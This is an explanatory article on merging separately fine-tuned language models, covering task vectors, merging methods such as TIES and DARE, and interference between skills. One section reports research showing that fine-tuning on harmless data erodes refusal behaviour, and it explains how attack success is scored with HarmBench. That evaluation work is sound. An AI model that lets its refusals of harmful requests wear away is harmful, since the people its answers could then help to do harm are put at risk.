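# Merging separately fine-tuned language models: interference between skills and loss of safety behaviour

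## Fine-tuned models, task vectors and why their weights can be averaged

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by arithmetic on their weights, the numbers they learn in training. The networks usually began as copies of the same model and were then trained separately, for instance one on mathematics and another on computer code. The merged network is the same size as each network that went into it and takes the same amount of computation to run. Merging requires no further training and none of the original training data. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes a niche technique that became a mainstream part of language model development within about two years. However, the merged model may be worse at some skills than the models it was made from, or may carry out harmful requests that the original model would have declined.

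### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how each layer transforms its input. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit the training text. Pre-training does this on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues from the pre-trained weights on a smaller dataset, often pairs of requests and desired answers, making the model more likely to give those answers.

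The shared starting point is called the base model, and a copy of it fine-tuned on one task, domain or deployment is called an expert. The base model can be either a purely pre-trained model or a chat model that already follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each expert takes up as much storage as the base model. In *LoRA* (2021), Hu, Shen and colleagues proposed a cheaper way. The weights of one layer form a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W₀ and trains two thin matrices beside it, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, so that the layer computes with

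W₀ + BA

The rank r is small. In GPT-3, where d is as high as 12,288, a square matrix of that width has about 151 million entries, while the two thin matrices at rank 4 have about 98,000 together. The pair of thin matrices is called a LoRA adapter, and LoRA cut the stored file for a fine-tuned GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the base model. Because the product BA has the same shape as W₀, a developer can add it to the frozen weights after training and get an ordinary model of the original size. This makes adapters as easy to merge as fully fine-tuned models.

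### The task vector

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the quantity on which most merging methods work. Write θ₀ for all the weights of the base model and θ₁ for those of an expert. The task vector is the difference, parameter by parameter:

τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀

It records what fine-tuning changed and nothing else. For a LoRA expert it is simply BA in each adapted layer (times a fixed scaling factor) and zero everywhere else. Adding the task vector back to the base model with a multiplier λ, the merging coefficient, gives θ₀ + λτ₁. At λ = 1 this is the expert again, at λ = 0 it is the base model, and values in between give a weakened expert. With several experts, the merged model in the notation of *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) comes to

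θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

Plain averaging of n experts is the special case in which every task vector is added to the base model at λ = 1/n. Suppose one parameter is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in a mathematics expert and 0.49 in a coding expert. The task vector entries are +0.03 and −0.01, and the average is 0.51. The mathematics expert's change has shrunk to a third of its size, and the coding expert's change has reversed. Whether this matters depends on how the network responds to such shifts, and there is no general reason to expect it to respond well.

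### Why unrelated networks do not average

A neural network is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging two good sets of weights may well produce a useless network. One cause is that many arrangements of the weights compute the same function. Suppose a layer has two hidden units (the intermediate values a layer computes), one of which responds to dates and the other to names. If the two units are swapped, and their outgoing connections are swapped to match, the network still computes the same function. But averaging the original with the swapped version makes each unit half a date detector and half a name detector. As Song and Zheng note, a network with L hidden layers of n units each has (n!)ᴸ equivalent orderings, and nothing makes two networks trained from separate random starting points settle on the same one.

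Researchers measure the damage along the straight line between two models. Let α run from 0 to 1 and define

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂

The loss barrier is the highest loss on this line minus the mean loss of its two ends:

barrier = max L(θ(α)) − ½(L(θ₁) + L(θ₂))

Two models have linear mode connectivity when the barrier is close to zero, so that every blend of the two performs about as well as they do. (Some writers, Song and Zheng among them, subtract the loss of the worse endpoint instead of the mean, which gives a smaller figure when the endpoints differ.)

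Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) gave the formal definition in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measuring error rate instead of loss and counting a rise below two percentage points as no barrier. They made two copies of an image classifier with random initial weights and trained both on the same images in different random orders. For every network except the smallest, error along the line between the two trained copies' weights rose to the level of random guessing. They then trained one network for a while before copying it. The barrier disappeared when they made the copies after 3% of training for a small network, and after 20% for a larger one trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. It did not return when they trained these later copies for the full number of steps, so the shorter time apart did not explain the result. The shared early training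 had determined which region of weight space both copies would end in.

Language models show the same problem at larger scale. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, interpolated between independently trained Pythia models and found barriers ranging from 9.89 at the smallest size, 14 million parameters, to 4.60 at one billion. If the loss is in natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of 4.6 means that the probability of the correct next token typically falls to about a hundredth of its previous value. Rearranging one model so that its weights matched the other's as closely as possible hardly helped. Training the rearrangements of both models to lower the loss along the line, without changing what either model computes, reduced the barriers to between 0.18 and 0.86. Much of the obstacle was therefore a mismatch of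 arrangement, but removing it takes data and further optimisation, which are much of what merging is supposed to avoid.

### Why fine-tunes of one base often do

Experts fine-tuned from one base model mostly escape this. Pre-training has already given each hidden unit its role, and fine-tuning is usually too small a change to reassign it, so a given position in the weights means roughly the same thing in every expert. Song and Zheng add a bound from standard analysis. The loss at the midpoint of two models exceeds the mean of their losses by at most

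(K/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where K limits how sharply the loss can curve and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the models. For two experts with the same base that distance is just the distance between their task vectors, which is short when fine-tuning was light. K can be enormous for a real network, so the formula explains why small changes help without forecasting any particular merge.

Frankle and colleagues trained both copies on the same images, so their result doesn't show whether experts trained on different data stay connected. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, measured this for LoRA experts made from the Qwen 3.5 models, with one expert each for mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual text and safety. The average barrier between pairs grew with longer training but stayed below 0.35, even at five times the number of steps that was best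 for each expert on its own. Li and Shen's figure of 4.60 is much higher, though they used different models and test text, so the results are only roughly comparable. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that the low rank of the adapters keeps the experts close to the base model. Full fine-tuning lacks this constraint, so it may lead to higher barriers.

### Model soups

Developers commonly fine-tune a model many times with different settings and keep only the best run. *Model soups* (2022), the paper that made averaging popular for fine-tuned models, tested whether the discarded runs were still useful, a more modest aim than combining skills. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model pre-trained on images with captions, 72 times on ImageNet, with random choices of learning rate, training length and other settings. They then averaged the models' weights in two main ways. A uniform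 soup is the mean of all the models. A greedy soup starts with the model most accurate on held-out images, tries adding the others in order of accuracy, and keeps each one only if the average's held-out accuracy does not fall.

The best single model classified 80.38% of the test images correctly, compared with 79.97% for the uniform soup and 81.03% for the greedy soup, which kept five models. On five altered test sets, which include sketches and deliberately difficult photographs, the uniform soup scored 51.45% and the greedy soup 50.75%, against 47.83% for the best single model. A greedy soup of 14 out of 58 fine-tunes of a much larger vision model scored 90.94% on ImageNet, just above the previous record of 90.88%. Gains were smaller on text classification, mostly below one point across two language models and four tests, and two of the eight comparisons showed no gain.

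Even here, averaging did not always work. Wortsman and colleagues found barriers between some of the fine-tuned models, mainly those trained with high learning rates, which had moved far from the base model. The greedy procedure left such models out because they were also less accurate, but the uniform soup included them because it averages every model.

All 72 models were fine-tuned on the same images and labels and differed only in how they were trained, so a single loss measured success for all of them. The soup results are good evidence that averaging need not break a network, but not that it preserves different skills. Most later work merges models trained for different tasks. A mathematics expert and a coding expert each have a low loss on their own data, but neither has the other's skill. Moving the weights from one towards the other weakens the first skill while adding the second,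 and the midpoint may keep enough of both or too little of either. Methods such as task arithmetic, which adds task vectors with chosen coefficients, and TIES, which first removes small and conflicting changes, are designed to improve on the midpoint.

### How refusal gets into the weights, and how ordinary fine-tuning wears it away

Pre-training teaches a model to continue text, including text that would help someone do harm. The model learns to refuse later, during safety training. Developers fine-tune it on harmful requests paired with refusals, then usually train it on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training moves the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation uses such comparisons without the second model, and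 other variants use judgements from an AI system instead of people. All of these methods change the model's weights, so later changes to the weights can undo their effects.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that even a little fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety behaviour. They fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, for a single pass over popular datasets of harmless instructions: the text datasets Alpaca and Dolly, and LLaVA-Instruct, which pairs text with images. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers with the worst grade. The rates before fine-tuning vary because each dataset came with its own system prompt (standing instructions placed before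 the conversation).

| Model | Harmless training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Deliberately harmful data does far more damage. A hundred such examples took GPT-3.5 Turbo to 91.8%, but in the harmless case nobody was trying to remove the safety behaviour. Qi and colleagues offer two possible causes. The model may forget its safety training, because the new objective covers only the new data and doesn't reward keeping old refusals. Or training for helpfulness may conflict directly with harmlessness, because every example shows the model complying. High learning rates and small batches generally made the loss of safety worse. Mixing refusal examples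 into the Alpaca data brought GPT-3.5 Turbo down from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above its level before fine-tuning.

The effect also appears with newer models, with adapters, and with narrower data than Alpaca and Dolly, which are broad collections of instructions. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially weakened refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did. An expert's task vector can therefore contain a loss of refusal as well as the intended skill. If a merged model refuses less than its base, the merge may have caused the drop, or it may already have been present in one of the experts. Distinguishing the two requires a safety test of each expert before merging.

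### Refusal rate and attack success rate

Many studies of merging score safety with HarmBench, a collection of 510 harmful behaviours that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) assembled, 400 of them in text and 110 involving images. The tester sends N prompts meant to draw out a behaviour, lets the model write up to 512 tokens in reply, and passes each reply to a classifier c, which returns 1 if the model carried out the behaviour and 0 if not. The attack success rate is the mean:

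attack success rate = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

For most behaviours, the classifier is a fine-tuned language model that counts a clear attempt at the behaviour as a success. A request for malicious software succeeds even if the code has bugs, because the test is meant to measure willingness separately from competence.

Older tests, which take less compute, look for stock refusal phrases and count any reply without one as a successful attack. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for testing fine-tuned models, scores replies to AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts, this way and also grades their harmfulness from 1 to 5. Phrase matching is fragile. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the permitted reply length could shift the resulting attack success rate by up to 30%, so comparisons between papers that use different settings are unreliable.

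Papers also differ in whether a higher score is better. Some report the attack success rate, where lower is better. Kozodoi and colleagues also use HarmBench, but they report the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines, where higher is better. A score of "60% on HarmBench" can therefore describe a fairly cautious model or a dangerous one. Neither metric measures over-refusal, which is declining harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Researchers test for that separately, for example with the safe prompts in XSTest.

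Refusal rate and attack success rate do not reliably add up to 100%. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compares refusal decisions with labels from Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on 91,090 replies to harmful prompts. The two disagreed on 9,653 replies, or 10.6%. A model can open with an apology and then comply, or it can fail to refuse and still produce nothing harmful. The second case matters particularly for merging, because a merge that damages a model until it writes gibberish lowers both rates. A paper measuring refusals would then report a loss of safety, while one measuring attack success would report a gain.

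## How the main merging methods work

Most merging methods combine the experts' task vectors one parameter at a time. They differ in the rule for combining, and a model with only four parameters is enough to show how. Suppose that two experts have the task vectors

τ₁ = (0.4, −0.3, 0.02, 0.5)

τ₂ = (−0.1, −0.2, 0.3, 0.01)

Fine-tuning moved the first parameter in opposite directions in the experts (a sign conflict) and the second in the same direction. The third parameter changed much only in expert 2, and the fourth only in expert 1.

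### Weighted averaging

The simplest method multiplies each expert's weights by a fraction and sums the results, with fractions that add up to 1:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ

Because the fractions add up to 1, this equals the base model plus w₁τ₁ + w₂τ₂ + … + wₙτₙ. With two equal fractions, as in a uniform model soup, the merged task vector is

(0.15, −0.25, 0.16, 0.255)

In the first coordinate, the opposite changes partly cancel, leaving (0.4 − 0.1)/2 = 0.15. The second is halfway between two similar changes, so it stays close to both. The third and fourth are about half of what one expert had learned, because the other expert barely changed those parameters but counts equally in the average. Using fractions of 0.75 and 0.25 instead gives (0.275, −0.275, 0.09, 0.3775), which preserves more of expert 1's changes but keeps less than a third of expert 2's largest change.

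### Task arithmetic

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* drops the requirement that the fractions add up to 1. In the usual form, one merging coefficient λ multiplies the sum of all the task vectors:

θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

The sum in the example is (0.3, −0.5, 0.32, 0.51). Multiplying it by λ = 0.5 gives the plain average again. At λ = 1 the third and fourth coordinates return to about full size, but the second reaches −0.5, further than either expert moved it. Because λ scales every coordinate, lowering it to correct the second also shrinks the third and fourth. Developers choose λ by trying several values on held-out data. On eight image classification tasks, merges of two experts kept 98.9% of the experts' own accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%.

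Developers can also subtract a task vector to weaken a behaviour:

θ = θ₀ − λτ

Subtracting expert 2 at λ = 1 changes the base model by (0.1, 0.2, −0.3, −0.01), the reverse of what fine-tuning did. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, which made 57% of its outputs toxic. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model reduced its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning the original model on non-toxic comments reduced the share of toxic outputs only to 1.8%. Adding a random vector of the same size had no effect, so the reduction depended on the task vector's direction.

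Task vectors can be added and subtracted to use an analogy, "A is to B as C is to D". If the task vector for D is missing, τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A) can stand in for it. The researchers used this to classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without any labelled Yelp data. They started with a task vector for sentiment in Amazon reviews, added one from training on unlabelled Yelp text and subtracted one from training on unlabelled Amazon text. With T5-base, this gave 93.0% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for a model fine-tuned only on Amazon sentiment and 93.4% for one fine-tuned on labelled Yelp reviews.

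### SLERP

Averaging two vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. The two task vectors in the example have lengths of 0.71 and 0.37, but their average has a length of only 0.42. Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, comes from computer animation and avoids this shrinkage by moving along an arc instead of a straight line. In the version that *RAIN-Merging* (2026) describes, the method first scales both sets of weights, w₁ and w₂, to length 1. With Ω for the angle between them and t for a position between 0 and 1, it then computes

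[sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] w₁ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] w₂

It does this separately for each block of weights, such as one layer's matrix, and then restores the original length. The two task vectors in the example are 83 degrees apart. Interpolating halfway between them and restoring the mean of their lengths, 0.54, gives about (0.11, −0.35, 0.30, 0.27). Expert 2 has more influence than in the plain average because scaling both vectors to length 1 removes the advantage of expert 1's longer vector.

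In practice, SLERP usually makes less difference than this. *RAIN-Merging* applies the formula to whole weights rather than task vectors, and the weights of two lightly fine-tuned copies of one model point in almost the same direction. The angle Ω between them is therefore close to zero, which makes the two factors close to 1 − t and t, and SLERP nearly an ordinary weighted average. The formula also takes only two models, so merging more requires an extension such as Multi-SLERP.

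### TIES

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) argued in *TIES-MERGING* that averaging loses information because near-zero changes dilute large ones and opposite changes cancel. Both effects appear in the example. Their method has three steps.

1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the k% of entries that are largest in size, whatever their sign, and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign: for each parameter, add up the trimmed entries and take the sign of the total.
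3. Merge: for each parameter, average only the non-zero entries that have the elected sign.

If τ̂ᵢ is expert i's trimmed entry for a parameter, and A is the set of experts whose entry has the elected sign, the merged entry is

τ = (1/|A|) × (sum of τ̂ᵢ over the experts in A)

The developer then multiplies the merged task vector by λ and adds it to the base model. Keeping the three largest entries of each task vector in the example gives the following.

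| Parameter | Expert 1, trimmed | Expert 2, trimmed | Total | Elected sign | TIES | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 | + | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 | − | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | + | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | + | 0.5 | 0.255 |

For the first parameter, the total is positive, so TIES discards expert 2's −0.1 and keeps expert 1's full 0.4. The experts agree on the second parameter, so TIES averages their values as before. For the third, trimming has removed expert 1's 0.02, and the average ignores zeros, so the merged value is expert 2's full 0.3. Likewise, the fourth keeps expert 1's full 0.5 because trimming has removed expert 2's 0.01.

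The first parameter shows how the election works. TIES weights each vote by the size of the update, so with two experts the larger update wins every conflict, whether or not it is the better one. If expert 2's whole task vector had been five times as large, perhaps because of a higher learning rate, its update to this parameter would have been −0.5 and would have overridden expert 1's 0.4. With more experts, one large update can outweigh several small ones, as when a single update of −0.4 overrides three of +0.1. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same point about merging two agents whose updates agreed in sign about as often as chance. TIES therefore came down to "an arbitrary magnitude-based selection" for roughly half of the entries that survived trimming in both agents.

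Yadav and colleagues supported the method with experiments on models that are now old and small. Many of the experiments used eleven experts built on T0-3B, a model with three billion parameters. Each expert was trained for a different language task using a small adapter. Keeping only the largest 20% of the entries in each task vector left the experts about as accurate as before. Reversing the signs of those entries ruined performance, but doing the same to the other 80% made little difference.

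Sign conflicts persisted after trimming, even between two experts, and became more common with each expert added. They were about as common among ten models fine-tuned on the same task as among models fine-tuned on different tasks. A sign conflict is therefore weak evidence that two skills are incompatible. Yadav and colleagues suspect that large models can learn the same task through many different sets of parameter changes, so separate training runs may push the same parameter in opposite directions.

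Merging all eleven adapters gave these average scores:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 63.9 |
| TIES | 66.4 |
| Separate experts, each on its own task | 71.4 |
| TIES with signs from the jointly trained model | 72.0 |
| Joint training | 73.1 |

Better signs therefore closed most of the gap to joint training, but they came from a jointly trained model, which merging is supposed to make unnecessary. Estimating the signs from just 32 examples per task raised TIES only to 67.7. The researchers also removed one part of the method at a time and measured the drop in performance on validation data. For the adapters, the score fell by 0.1 points without trimming, 1.1 without the election, 3.2 when the trimmed zeros were counted in the average, and 5.2 when λ was fixed at 1 instead of tuned. Much of the benefit thus came from keeping updates at full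 size and choosing a good coefficient, and less from resolving conflicts.

### DARE

Trimming by size assumes that small changes matter least. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, proposed removing changes at random instead. Their method, DARE (drop and rescale), sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and divides the surviving entries by 1 − p:

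τ̂ = 0 with probability p

τ̂ = τ/(1 − p) otherwise

Rescaling keeps a layer's expected output the same. A layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, so each entry of the task vector contributes separately to the total. DARE keeps an entry τ with probability 1 − p and multiplies it by 1/(1 − p) if kept, so its expected value is (1 − p) × τ/(1 − p) = τ. Individual entries will differ from their expected values in any one random draw, but the errors largely cancel when a layer sums thousands of inputs.

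With four parameters they do not. If p = 0.5 and the draw removes the first and third entries of τ₁ and the second and fourth of τ₂, the remaining entries double, giving (0, −0.6, 0, 1.0) and (−0.2, 0, 0.6, 0). Their average is (−0.1, −0.3, 0.3, 0.5). The first parameter's merged value now comes only from expert 2, although a different draw could have kept expert 1's entry instead. DARE reduces collisions because two experts seldom keep the same entry. At p = 0.9, both entries survive at only 1% of parameters. DARE has no rule for resolving the conflicts that remain, so developers use it to prepare task vectors for another method, such as TIES, in a combination called DARE-TIES.

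Yu and colleagues found that they could usually remove 90% of the changes that fine-tuning had made to a language model with little effect. WizardMath-70B, a mathematics model, still worked well with 99% removed, but its versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters did not. The remaining changes had to be rescaled. In the 7-billion version, removing 90% of the changes without rescaling reduced the average similarity between the model's internal activations and those of the original fine-tuned model to about 0.68, where 1 means the same direction. With rescaling, it stayed above 0.95.

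DARE also needs the changes to be small, which in these models meant mostly below 0.002. WizardCoder-Python-13B was fine-tuned from Code Llama, which is Llama 2 with much more training on code. When the researchers measured its changes from Llama 2 instead, many exceeded 0.01, and dropping just 10% of the changes reduced its score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 63.4% to zero.

The benefit for merging was less consistent. Yu and colleagues used task arithmetic to combine three 13-billion-parameter models, tuned for instruction following, mathematics and coding. Adding DARE raised the HumanEval score from 18.3% to 23.2% but lowered the GSM8K score from 58.5% to 56.5%. On older, smaller text classifiers, the average gain was below one point for each of the five merging methods they tried, and zero for one of them. An expert can lose most of its changes because many are redundant, but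 removing them does not necessarily make merging work well.

### Fisher merging and singular-vector methods

Fisher merging is a weighted average with a different set of fractions for each parameter. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, weight each expert's value by its Fisher information F, an estimate of how strongly changing that parameter would alter the expert's predictions. If every expert has equal overall importance, the merged value of one parameter is

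θ = (F₁θ₁ + F₂θ₂ + … + Fₙθₙ) / (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ)

To estimate F, the developer runs the expert on N training examples and averages the squared gradients of its log-probabilities. This takes about as much compute as training on those examples and requires access to some of the data. If the experts have equal values of F, the result is the plain average. If the first parameter in the example had F = 1 for expert 1 and F = 9 for expert 2, the merged change would be (0.4 − 0.9)/10 = −0.05. It takes the sign of expert 2's update, which is smaller, because the parameter matters more to expert 2's predictions. On Yadav and colleagues' eleven adapters, Fisher merging scored 62.2, between plain averaging and task arithmetic.

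Singular-vector methods treat each layer's task vector as a matrix and decompose it into UΣVᵀ, a sum of simple patterns whose strengths (the singular values) lie on the diagonal of Σ. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) describes two of these methods. TSV-Merge keeps the strongest 1/n of the patterns from each of n experts, adjusts them so they no longer overlap, and adds them together. Iso-C adds up the task vectors, then replaces every singular value of the sum with their mean so that no single pattern dominates. If the four parameters in the example formed a 2-by-2 matrix, the sum (0.3, −0.5, 0.32, 0.51) would have singular values of about 0.71 and 0.44. Iso-C would set both to 0.58, giving (0.405, −0.41, 0.41, 0.405).

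### Comparisons on current language models

Hitit and colleagues also tested six methods on four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they gathered twelve public fine-tunes with widely varying purposes, merged random subsets of two to twelve, and scored the results on 16 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Only task arithmetic gave reliable gains. Every task arithmetic merge of six or more fine-tunes beat the base model, by an average of 0.7 to 1.0 points. Merging all twelve also beat the best single fine-tune for three of the four base models.

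The method Hitit and colleagues call task arithmetic was in effect plain averaging. MergeKit, the software they used, divides the sum of the task vectors by the number of experts by default, and they set λ to 1. The task vectors pointed in mostly unrelated directions, so their average was short and the merged model stayed close to the base. When the researchers turned the division off, accuracy fell quickly as λ rose. TIES has less protection against this loss because it discards entries that would have cancelled out, which leaves a longer merged vector. In the four-parameter example, the TIES result has a length of 0.75, which is longer than either task vector and nearly twice the length of the average. Hitit and colleagues found that TIES lost accuracy steadily as λ rose, and they ran it at λ = 0.1.

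Most of the individual fine-tunes in their test scored below their own base models on the benchmarks, so the test favours methods that barely change the base model. The benchmarks also do not measure whether a merged model kept each expert's speciality. In a smaller test, Hitit and colleagues merged three mathematics experts and three medical experts. For Qwen3 8B, the merge of all six performed almost as well in each field as a merge of only that field's three experts, whichever method they used.

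Panariello, Marczak and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and Efficient Low-Rank Model Merging in Core Space*, merged six LoRA experts based on Llama 3 8B. Each expert was trained on a different dataset of natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The team measured retained skill as the merged model's accuracy relative to each expert's own.

| Method | Hitit and colleagues: change from base model, twelve mixed experts | Panariello and colleagues: expert accuracy kept, six related experts |
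|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | +1.02 points | 90.4% |
| TIES | +0.13 points | 91.1% |
| DARE-TIES | not tested | 89.4% |
| TSV-Merge | −2.36 points | 92.6% |
| Iso-C | −5.36 points | 57.1% |

TSV-Merge did worse than the base model in one study and was the best method in the other, so a method's rank in one setting doesn't reliably predict its rank in another. The losses were also uneven, which the averages don't show. On the dataset QNLI, the first four methods in the table kept only 69% to 77% of the expert's accuracy.

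Panariello and colleagues improved most of these results by merging in different coordinates. Their method, Core Space, rewrites all the adapters in terms of one small shared set of directions, without losing information. Task arithmetic gives the same result in any such coordinates, but the other methods do not. TIES rose to 93.3%, TSV-Merge to 94.2% and Iso-C to 90.3%. Because the matrices were much smaller, TSV-Merge's running time fell from 56 minutes to 12 seconds.

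Neither study tested SLERP, but *Functionality-Oriented LLM Merging on the Fisher--Rao Manifold* (2026) reports average scores on five tests for SLERP and DARE-TIES as the number of merged models increases. With two models, SLERP scored 0.575 and DARE-TIES 0.517. With four, the multi-model form of SLERP scored 0.466 and DARE-TIES 0.437. With five, the scores fell to 0.239 and 0.238, and they did not recover as more models were added. The two methods use very different rules but both failed when the fifth model was added, so the cause may have been that particular model rather than the number of models or the choice of method.

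## What interference is and which measures of it predict a failed merge

Interference is the loss of an expert's behaviour that comes from combining its task vector with others. Measuring it directly takes two merges. *Task Arithmetic in Trust Region* (2025) defines the conflict that expert i causes for task j as the change in the loss on task j when expert i joins the merge:

conflict = Lⱼ(all experts merged) − Lⱼ(all experts except i merged)

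A positive value means that adding expert i made the merged model worse at task j. Developers can calculate it only after building and testing both merges, and it doesn't explain the loss. *Model Merging* (2026) notes that the field has no established formal definition of interference. Researchers also use "interference" for properties of the experts that they can measure before merging and expect to cause the loss.

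### Four properties of the experts

Four such properties are easy to confuse. The table gives a measure of each and its value for the two example experts from earlier, whose task vectors are (0.4, −0.3, 0.02, 0.5) and (−0.1, −0.2, 0.3, 0.01).

| Property | Measure | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite signs | Share of parameters that the task vectors push in opposite directions | 25% |
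| Unequal size | Length of the shorter task vector divided by that of the longer | 0.53 |
| Overlap of important parameters | Share of one expert's largest entries that are also among the other's largest | 67%, counting three entries each |
| Incompatible representations | Distance between the experts' hidden states on the same text | Requires running the models |

Each property could make a merge fail in a different way. Weight changes with opposite signs cancel when averaged. If one task vector is much longer than the other, it dominates the result. If both experts rely on the same parameters, a compromise may reduce the performance of both. Representations concern what the network computes rather than its weights. A hidden state is the list of values a layer passes on for one token, and if two experts produce very different hidden states for the same text, one merged model cannot reproduce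 both.

Overlap is the most disputed of the four. *Model Merging* treats overlap between the experts' singular vectors (the strongest patterns in each layer's task vector) as interference, and reports that removing it improves the merged model. But Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Mergeability* that pairs of experts merged better when their strongest input directions overlapped more. Yadav and colleagues found something similar for single parameters. A parameter's averaged change stayed larger when several experts had changed it substantially than when only one had, because near-zero changes from the other experts diluted the single large change. Overlap therefore does harm only if the experts' skills require different changes to the parameters they share, which a measure of overlap does not detect.

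### Sign conflict within a single task

TIES, a merging method, popularised the explanation that models interfere when fine-tuning moves the same parameter in opposite directions. It settles each of these sign conflicts by a vote. Yadav and colleagues found the conflicts about as common among models trained for the same task as among models trained for different tasks, so a conflict need not mean that two tasks are incompatible. When they compared ten public fine-tunes of the language model BERT for each task, the share of parameters in conflict approached 80% as they trimmed fewer of the fine-tuning changes.

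Such rates are unsurprising, because two unrelated updates have opposite signs half the time, and among ten unrelated updates, at least two disagree in sign at 99.8% of parameters. Conflicts become more common as more experts are merged, whatever the experts have learned. Yadav and colleagues also found that parameters with low sign agreement tended to have smaller changes, so many conflicts involve changes that matter little.

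Merging the ten same-task models still caused losses. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the plain average scored 59.9%, while running all ten models and combining their predictions scored 70.8%. Task arithmetic scored 71.8% and TIES 72.2%. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same, the plain average scored 78.2%, task arithmetic 86.0% and TIES 86.8%. Task arithmetic therefore achieved almost all of TIES's improvement over plain averaging, even though it has no rule for resolving sign conflicts. This is probably because it can use a larger merging coefficient, which restores the size of the parameter changes that averaging shrinks.

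### Merging collapse

In some merges, one task fails while the others survive. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, call this merging collapse when the expert for the failed task did well alone. They measure it with the merging loss:

merging loss = (merged model's score / expert's score − 1) × 100%

The researchers fine-tuned eight base models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and T5 families on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of English classification tests, producing one expert per task for each base model. They then merged each base model's eight experts using averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and SLERP. In a second experiment, they drew 25 groups of eight LoRA adapters from a public collection based on Mistral-7B and merged each group using averaging, task arithmetic and TIES. In about two thirds of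 the groups, the worst-hit task lost more than 30% of its expert's score. Only one group kept every task within 10% of its expert's score.

The losses for Qwen2.5-7B show how uneven the damage was.

| GLUE task | Expert's score | Averaging | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammar) | 86.1 | −4.2% | −27.7% | −100.0% |
| MNLI (inference) | 90.8 | −5.1% | −2.8% | −70.2% |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 88.0 | −15.9% | −37.0% | −64.1% |
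| QNLI (answering a question) | 95.3 | −7.4% | −32.5% | −47.0% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 88.0 | −28.2% | −28.2% | −28.2% |
| RTE (inference) | 89.9 | −2.0% | −0.4% | −47.0% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 96.0 | −1.6% | −1.7% | −100.0% |
| WNLI (pronouns) | 78.9 | −75.0% | −78.6% | −44.6% |

Some of these figures suggest failures other than a gradual loss of skill. All five methods had exactly 63.2% accuracy on QQP, as would be expected if the merged models gave the same answer to every question. The DARE merge scored zero on CoLA and SST-2, where guessing between two answers would get about half right, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers.

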